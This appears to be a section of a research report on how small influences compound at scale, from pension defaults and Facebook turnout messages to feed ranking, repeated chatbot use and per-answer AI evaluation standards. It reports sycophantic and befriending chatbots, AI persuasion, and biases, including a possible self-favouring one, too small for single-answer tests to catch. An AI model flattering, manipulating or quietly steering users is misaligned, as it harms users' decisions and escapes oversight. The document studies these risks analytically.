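Those results cover saving within one employer's plan, usually by people who stay. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions raise people's saving once they change jobs. They studied nine firms that introduced one or both. The new rules applied only to new staff, so the study compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The table gives results for the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone.

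| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| First year in the job only | 2.2 percentage points |
| First five years | 1.8 points |
| Employer contributions lost by people who leave early | 1.5 points |
| Savings that people withdraw when they leave | 0.6 points |

The drop from 2.2 to 1.8 happens because people without the default gradually start saving anyway, not because the default stops working on those it enrolled. This is easy to miss in a study that follows only the people exposed to an influence. AI advice could look more effective than it is for the same reason, if it moves someone in March into a better fund that she would have found by herself in October.

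Withdrawals account for the largest drop. Across the firms, people cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a job. Automatic yearly increases also did less than earlier research had suggested. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of people took the first increase and 29% the third, compared with the earlier estimate that 85% would accept them.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the long-run estimate assumes that people behave in every later job as they did in this one. When Choi and colleagues used the higher acceptance rates recorded by Vanguard, a large pension provider, the savings effects were still well below the earlier estimates. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative UK panel, and likewise found that the average gain had become modest after three years. But automatic enrolment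 substantially reduced inequality in savings, so a modest average can hide a large benefit to people who would otherwise have saved nothing.

Some of the extra saving also came from borrowing. When the UK made automatic enrolment compulsory, it randomly assigned start dates to small employers, which allowed a fair comparison. According to Beshears and colleagues, each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt. None of this proves that the erosion is bad for people, since someone who cashes in a small pension between jobs may need it for rent.

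An influence can lose three quarters of its initial effect and still matter a great deal if it affects something that compounds, such as savings. For a worker who earns £30,000, the remaining increase of 0.6% of pay is £180 a year, which grows to about £21,700 over 40 years at a 5% return. That is almost exactly what the slightly more expensive fund in the last section cost.

### A message to 61 million people

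The best-known evidence on tiny influences at large scale comes from Facebook. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote. The message had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

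In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public records to see who had voted. The message with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with either of the other groups. The version without faces made no detectable difference.

"A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization" estimates that Facebook's 2010 Election Day message directly caused about 60,000 extra votes. Applying the measured 0.39-point increase in turnout to all 60 million users who saw the message would give 234,000, but the estimate counts only users who could be matched to voting records. The paper attributes another 280,000 votes to the message's effect on those users' friends, though only close friends seemed to respond. The total of 340,000 is about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

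These totals are uncertain. The margin of error around 0.39 runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, so the direct effect could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000 votes. Facebook repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that turnout was 0.17 points higher among people assigned to see the messages, a difference that could have been due to chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.44. The paper estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them cast by friends of people assigned to see the messages.

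More than 14 million people in that analysis got both kinds of message, but only about 150,000 got neither, and the smaller group limited the precision of a result that was close to zero. To measure an influence of this size, an AI company would have to switch the feature off for hundreds of thousands of people, because adding more users who have the feature would not make up for a small comparison group.

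Higher turnout favours a party only if the extra voters lean its way. Bond and colleagues point out that 537 votes decided the 2000 presidential election in Florida. A message that brings out 340,000 people could change a result that close, but it would do so far more reliably if the company showed it only to one party's supporters. The people who saw the message couldn't have known whether this was happening, because it would have looked the same on every screen.

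### Changing what people see

One election-day message is a simple intervention, whereas recommender systems rank everything in a feed all day. Critics blame them for *affective polarisation*, meaning that people feel much more warmly toward their own party than toward the other.

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to test how feed ranking affects users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

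In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such sources fell to 36% of the content those users saw, compared with 54% for the other participants. Eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, showed no measurable change after up to three months. Meta had no power to block publication, and the researchers had registered their analysis before seeing the data, so it is unlikely that an effect was found and suppressed.

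So little changed partly because political content made up only about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw, so a new ranking had little of it to reorder. Another reason is that the participants' friends and families kept their old feeds, so the experiments could not show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody.

Later experiments targeted hostile posts more directly and without the platforms' help. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), built a browser extension that intercepts a user's feed on X, scores the posts with a language model and reorders them before they appear. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that they tested it on 1,256 Americans in summer 2024. After ten days with fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes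 or hostility to the other party, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties had shrunk by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. Combined, the five alternatives reduced the study's index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap in feelings by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

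The null results from 2020 and the small effect in 2024 may not conflict. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that, so the earlier experiment would probably have missed it. A trial of 23,000 people can find no measurable effect from an influence that matters across 200 million.

The 2024 result is fragile. The researchers measured ten main outcomes, and if those outcomes were independent and none of the feeds had any effect, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" finding. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, down from 16,823 at the start, though dropout was similar across groups. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw many unaltered posts. A platform that changed its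 own ranking could have a larger effect, particularly if people began writing posts to suit the new ranking.

Six months of treatment did not produce a larger change than ten days. The two experiments used different rankings and platforms, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a feed's influence keeps growing. Another experiment, described by Stray and colleagues, switched people on X between its ranked and chronological feeds. It found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on affective polarisation.

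### When a system learns from choices it shaped

Experiments that change a feed for a few months may miss a slower *feedback loop*. A recommender system learns what people like from their clicks, but they can click only on what it shows them.

Suppose a woman likes sport and politics equally, but in her first week on a news app she happens to click on six stories about politics and four about sport. The app then fills 60% of her feed with politics. If she clicks on both kinds of story at the same rate, 60% of her clicks the next week will also be on politics. The share stays at 60%, but the app's records now seem to confirm a preference she doesn't have.

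Politics' share of the feed grows if the system favours whichever topic is ahead. If each topic's share of the feed is proportional to the square of its share of last week's clicks, politics goes from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. By the fourth week the reader hardly sees any sport, and her clicks make it look as if she has lost interest in it.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests a related idea with a mathematical model and controlled experiments. In the second experiment, combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement increased both polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This is good evidence that such a feedback loop can occur with real people, but weaker evidence of how strong it would be on a platform where they have other things to read and friends to talk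 to.

Real feeds look less extreme than the example. According to Nyhan and colleagues, about 21% of American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources in 2020, while 23% got less than a quarter from them. The share above three quarters was also about 21% among people who used Facebook every day. It should have been higher for these heavier users if the ranking steadily pushed people toward like-minded sources.

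People resist and add to these loops in ways that simple models leave out. When Nyhan's team showed users less content from like-minded sources, the users engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded content they still saw. Friends, habits and news from elsewhere also affect what people click. If most clicks on recommendations would have happened anyway, as Sharma, Hofman and Watts estimated for Amazon, much of what a system learns from clicks reflects the user rather than its own past suggestions.

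The comparison is limited, however, because the Facebook figures are a snapshot and measure whether people see their own side's content, not whether everyone is coming to read, buy or believe the same things. To measure this convergence, researchers would need a similar population that had lived for years without ranked feeds, and hardly any such population is left.

Personal AI assistants could create another sort of loop, in which the assistant relies on an outdated picture of the user's values and pulls her back towards it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model this possibility in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In each round, the assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that would suit her present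 circumstances.

Now suppose her circumstances keep changing by an amount *v* each round. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, these equations imply that she settles at a constant distance behind:

gap between her values and her circumstances = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the gap is *v*/*w*. The gap doubles if the assistant influences her as fast as it learns about her, and grows to eleven times *v*/*w* if it influences her ten times as fast as it learns. A new mother might keep getting investment ideas chosen for the risk-taker she was at 25, and keep seeing herself as a risk-taker for longer than she otherwise would.

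In the model, people use the assistant more when its picture of them matches their own values. They don't check whether the picture or the values still fit the world, so both can go out of date together while the user remains perfectly satisfied. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that updates quickly largely avoids it. But the model assumes that users' values are pulled towards the assistant's picture of them, and it contains no data on how strong that pull is in real people.

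### Attention is a poor measure of benefit

Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. This can serve users badly, because what they engage with most is often not what is good for them. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that toxic posts and posts hostile to the other side get more engagement, and that Twitter users felt angry or sad when reading the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them.

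Their own experiment shows that engagement can rise or fall without a matching change in benefit to users. The alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. Polarisation fell, but people reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and well-being didn't measurably change. A company that looked only at time spent would have judged the same set of changes a success on X and a failure on Facebook, and in both cases would have learned little about whether its users were better off.

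For AI advice, the equivalent measures are how often people return and whether they press thumbs-up. Both are convenient but can reward flattery, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. The pension studies used a better measure, which was how much money people had kept. This took years to find out, and it made the intervention look much less impressive.

### How AI advice differs

AI advice is not simply a new kind of nudge, and the differences don't all point the same way.

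People usually ask for a chatbot's advice, which tends to give it more weight than a letter nobody requested. But a chatbot that waits for questions has no influence on the many choices people never bring to it, whereas a default reaches everyone who does nothing. An assistant that also sets defaults would have both advantages.

The advice is also personal, because a chatbot can respond to one person's debts and worries, while a city sends much the same letter to 10,000 residents. The measured gain from personalizing advice is modest so far. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, it raised how often people said they followed the advice by about four percentage points. Tomašev and colleagues cite a stronger result, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information.

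An AI can argue for options as well as arrange them, which may be its most important difference from nudges and recommender systems. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, showing sponsored books first, a classic nudge, had only about a sixth of the effect of having the chatbot argue for them. The effects of argument may also last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The feed experiments produced nothing comparable, though they weren't designed to persuade people through argument.

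Finally, people can question a chatbot's advice, which they can't do with the 3% on a pension form. They can ask why it recommended a fund, what the case against it is and whether anyone paid for the suggestion. This should protect them from some biased advice, provided they think to ask and the chatbot answers honestly. But a chatbot can also use the conversation to overcome an objection that would have stopped them from following the same advice in a letter.

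## Does AI influence grow with repeated use?

Over the first few days of use, people feel closer to a chatbot and become more willing to take its advice. Over several weeks, their attachment grows, but their preference for AI advice stays at its early level and friendly chatbots become less appealing. In laboratory tasks, people gradually pick up an AI's bias, though they become more accurate if the AI is accurate. The randomised trials lasted four weeks at most, so they can't show how years of use affect people's health or savings.

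### Trials that follow the same people

Experiments with a single conversation can't show whether influence accumulates, even if researchers contact people again later. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, participants reported back after two to three weeks but had talked to the chatbot only once. Comparing conversations from different dates is also inconclusive. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in Claude conversations over time, but the arrival of new kinds of users could explain the increase.

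Four randomised trials followed the same people over many sessions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Everyone used AI, so the trial had no untreated group.

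For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 conversations, and the rest had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics involving questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep, so that the chatbot's agreement could do harm. Akbulut and colleagues cite this trial alongside sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which did not test repeated use.

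In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a cold, formal version, and others got one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend them. They discussed either emotional matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

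When an AI repeatedly gives someone biased advice, their belief can level off near the AI's position, level off short of it because real-world experience partly offsets the advice, or keep drifting. The last column of the table compares each trial with these patterns.

| Trial | Grew | Stayed about level | Faded | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Closeness, perceived competence, willingness to follow advice | How appropriate the answers seemed | Comfort asking people for advice, in two of the three groups | Growth, but too short to tell levelling off from drift |
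| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Feeling understood by the AI | Preference for AI advice, after an early shift | Little | Mostly levelling off |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Sadness when conversations ended | Whether friendlier chatbots seemed more helpful | Appeal of the friendlier chatbots | Growing attachment, fading appeal |
| Fang and colleagues, 4 weeks | Nothing clear | Time spent per day | Loneliness and socialising, both slightly | Unclear, because everyone used AI |

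### Rising trust

If good experiences make people trust an AI more, its later answers could influence them more. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session, perceived competence by 0.15 and willingness to follow its advice by 0.08. These increases appeared in all three groups, so they came mainly from repeated use rather than from what the chatbot knew about its user. The estimates may be slightly too high because the analysis excludes the tenth of participants who dropped out, who may have been warming to the chatbot less.

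Willingness to follow advice can't keep rising by 0.08 standard deviations per session for long. An average ChatGPT user has 50 to 80 consultations a year, so at that rate it would rise by four to six standard deviations in a year, which would put nearly everyone at the top of the scale. Five days are too few to show when the growth slows.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that some attitudes level off quickly. Most people would rather ask friends and family for advice than an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The difference emerged early and lasted all three weeks without clearly growing. However, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less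 understood as the weeks passed. The two trials used different chatbots and questions, and many of Kirk's participants were discussing politics, so these trends may not hold for chatbots in general.

Rising trust matters for decisions only if it changes what people do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested a single conversation and found that trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people relied on it. Perceived competence rose over Akbulut's five sessions, so reliance might rise too. But Akbulut's trial recorded people's stated willingness to follow advice, and Maier's donation experiment showed that such statements can differ greatly from behaviour. There is not yet good reason to use a higher figure for experienced users than the working figure of 10 changed decisions per 100 consultations.

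Averages may hide a few people whose reliance grows a lot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users of AI companions who came to depend on a chatbot for advice after it repeatedly supported them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI said their use had "increased a lot", while others said it had "increased a little". The two groups differed in how often they used chatbots but not significantly in how long each session lasted. A warning that appears after an hour of chatting could therefore miss many dependent users. These self-reports can't show whether frequent use caused the dependence.

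### Memory and personalisation

So far, giving chatbots a memory of their users has had surprisingly little effect, although it could make their advice better suited to the user and harder to resist. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot. On the last day, participants also judged the AI's ideas for unusual uses of a household object, and those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

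After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised chatbots than from the plain one, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.41 for the questionnaire version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can seem intrusive if it has information about people before they have got used to it. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on. It did have the same instructions to tailor its answers, and these may have changed its style in a way people disliked. The gaps had narrowed by the fifth day, but the published trends imply that people were still less willing to follow advice from either personalised version than from the plain one.

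Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference to most outcomes. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. The friendlier chatbots seemed more personal even without a memory, which may be why adding one had so little effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 38% to 44% of people changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, regardless of how warm it was or how much it tailored its answers to them.

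The clearest sign of accumulation was that people shared more personal details from one session to the next. The number rose by about 0.16 per session with the plain chatbot and by 0.25 with the memory version. An assistant that had collected such details for years, along with emails and bank records, would have far more information about its user than any chatbot in these trials had. The trials were also too short for people's circumstances to change much, so they don't test the worry of Tomašev and colleagues that an assistant will hold users to an outdated picture of themselves.

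### Fewer other sources

AI's influence could also grow if people stop asking anyone else for advice. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with someone they trusted. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

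In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so this result compares two kinds of chatbot and doesn't show whether AI advice in general makes people less satisfied.

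After five days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people who used the plain or memory version were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. Those who used the questionnaire version showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that its use of a large bank of facts made it seem more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. The trial had no untreated group, however, so we can't rule out that five days of thinking about difficult relationships made people warier of asking others.

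Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for where they started on each measure. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants chose how long to talk beyond a required minimum. A breakup during the month, for example, could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT more. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, which the researchers note could be due to holidays or the season.

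None of these results shows that people consult fewer sources before making a decision. Doing so could remove an important check on bias. Spiro argues that a colleague who disagrees may prompt someone to think again, whereas an AI that has learned the same human errors will tend to confirm them.

### Picking up an AI's bias

Repeated exposure to AI can also change how people judge things before they see the AI's answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

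Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the lean because the answers were noisy. If people's answers depend little on the faces, a program will be right most often by choosing the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a lean of 3 percentage points added, its lean was also 3 points, but when they used random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time.

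In the next stage, new participants judged 300 sets of faces, each time giving their own answer before seeing the program's. They answered "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last, about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the program's 65%. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. Belief that the answers came from an AI explains part of the difference. When the researchers described the program as a person, its influence still grew, but the rate reached only 55%.

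The program's bias was fixed, so people's answers should eventually level off near it, though the experiment ended before they did. In a second task, people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving right. Those who worked with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points overestimated by about 5 points themselves, on average over five blocks, and their error was still growing at the end. With an accurate algorithm, people's errors shrank by about 3.6 points and were still shrinking at the end. So repeated use can improve people's judgement as well as bias it. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

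Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest newer evidence comes from hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026). People copied a moderately biased AI's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The experiments show that people adopt an AI's bias, but not that the effect grows with use.

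A bias that grows between one person and one AI program may weaken when many people are involved. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which stories became less diverse when networks of AIs revised them, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in networks that mix people and AIs.

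### Losing the skill to check advice

Someone who stops practising a skill may become worse at noticing when an AI is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool in the three months before and after its introduction (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

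The fall may have other causes. Zhou points out that the patients differed before and after the tool arrived, that it is unclear whether later patients were randomly assigned to be examined without AI, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, adds that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits would probably be faster to reverse than a loss of skill.

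*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal. A newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used a similar tool. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

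| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with the tool. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse, adjusting for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not one of about 5 percentage points. The inexperienced group's result is less certain because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The two studies also used different tools and counted different kinds of growth.

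Other evidence is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded after early productivity gains. That would be growth in AI's influence over a much longer period than in any of the chatbot trials.

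These doctors had skills built over years of practice, but someone who has never compared pension fees has no such skill to lose. Using AI could help her learn or let her avoid learning. Denton and colleagues cite evidence for both among students, who can benefit when a tool guides them through the work but may learn less when it only supplies answers. People are more likely to lose skill at things they already do often, such as budgeting or planning meals.

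### Novelty and learning from mistakes

Some of an AI's appeal wears off with repeated use. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Companies train models partly on ratings of single conversations, so they may overestimate how much people will like a friendly manner after a month.

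As the chatbots' appeal faded, participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the friendlier chatbots. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may have more to do with saying goodbye than with attachment building steadily.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. If wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, a quarter of people would fit this pattern by chance, so the 23% is weak evidence of dependency. The comparison between randomly assigned chatbots is better evidence, and it implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 given a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one.

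At least one opinion changed only with repetition. After a month, people with a friendlier chatbot scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious than people with a colder one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Even a month with a friendlier chatbot made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

People can also learn from bad advice, as they did in Jones's experiments when the researchers told them the correct answers. Participants in the trials of personal advice had little chance to do this. Five days may be too short, for example, to find out whether a chatbot's suggestion to set firmer boundaries with a sister was wise. In this respect, the trials may overstate how much trust grows in ordinary use, at least for advice with quick results.

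### What years of use might do

Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would intensify or level off over months or years. The longest chatbot trials described here had about 20 to 28 sessions over four weeks. An average ChatGPT user would take perhaps three to seven months to have that many consultations. Both trials measured loneliness, and Kirk's also measured depression and anxiety, but neither measured whether repeated advice made people physically healthier or richer. Both relied mostly on ratings, and it is hard to convert a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in social satisfaction into friendships lost or money saved.

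Longer trials are difficult partly because people drop out. About 11% of participants left Kirk's trial within a month. If people kept leaving at that rate, only a quarter would remain after a year and 6% after two. Models also change quickly. Ibrahim's trial, which ran in early 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A five-year trial of one model would produce results about software that hardly anyone still used.

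Researchers could lose fewer people by asking permission to use pension and medical records instead of sending surveys.

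## Are standards for each single answer enough?

Checking answers one at a time catches faults visible in the answer itself, such as a dangerous dose or empty flattery. It misses small biases that appear only across thousands of acceptable answers, and harm that comes from what people do after the conversation. Standards for single answers can still be effective at large scale, because retraining a model once can correct all its later answers, and a company can set those standards with their total effect in mind.

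### How companies judge answers now

AI companies write down how their models should behave, in Anthropic's case in a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company moved from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to explaining why Claude should act in certain ways.

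Anthropic does take scale into account. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. For instance, a question about how many painkillers are dangerous comes mostly from worried parents and careful patients but occasionally from someone in despair, and the reply has to suit them all. Anthropic also warns Claude that, because it talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

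OpenAI (2025) has a similar document, the Model Spec, which promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It says that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and that ChatGPT must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, even by "selective emphasis". The main changes for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and questions with false premises.

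These rules take account of millions of users, but the model has to apply them within one conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everybody. That choice is reasonable, but it means the model isn't responsible for adding up the effects of its answers.

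Training mostly works answer by answer too. Usually, people compare answers to the same prompt, a preference model learns from their choices, and training rewards the chatbot for answers that score well. Companies can replace some of this feedback with written principles, but Denton and colleagues point out that this method also generally judges isolated outputs. When OpenAI sought the public's views on the Spec, it had people review prompts and responses it had selected in advance rather than comment on the whole document.

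*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses. In one, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking these percentages too seriously because they don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it comes up.

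### A bias that no single answer reveals

One of the Spec's examples shows how a bias could pass such a test. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that presents adoption as the better choice and approves one that gives the advantages and drawbacks of each. The approved answer reasonably discusses adoption first, as the user did. But if ChatGPT put adoption first however people worded the question, every answer would still pass, even though breeders might lose some customers.

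Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to pay off a loan or build up savings, in cases where a good adviser could defend either. The old version recommends saving 50% of the time and the new version 51%. If 10 million people ask, the new version will recommend saving to 100,000 more of them. A reviewer who reads one such recommendation can hardly tell which version gave it, because the new version is only 1.02 times as likely as the old one to recommend saving.

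To detect the shift, the company has to compare many answers from each version. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of answers it needs from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, called its power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.51, *n* is about 39,000.

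| Shift from 50% | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 385 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

Even if all 596 of OpenAI's prompts were about loans and savings, the test could reliably detect only a shift of about 8 points.

A company can have a model generate the 39,000 answers fairly cheaply, but knowing what to count is harder. Somebody first has to suspect that advice on loans has changed, and a company that checked 1,000 topics this way would get about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. There is also no reason to assume that 50% is the right rate. Perhaps most of the people asking have expensive loans, and the chatbot should tell 80% of them to pay the loan off. A test that counts recommendations is also not a per-interaction test, because it ignores whether each answer is acceptable.

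Companies may be less keen to look for biases that favour themselves. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany asks how the loyalty Anthropic expects of Claude would affect its answers to users comparing it with competitors. A slight preference for Claude would be hard to object to in any single answer.

### Tests that leave out the user

Results from isolated questions may not carry over to real conversations. In Maier's donation experiment, the model was far more generous when the researchers asked it directly than in conversation, so a tester who only asked it directly would probably have overestimated how much its advice would raise donations.

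Graders can also miss a danger because they don't know who is asking. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who wants to get in shape for a big event. Standard advice to eat a little less suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

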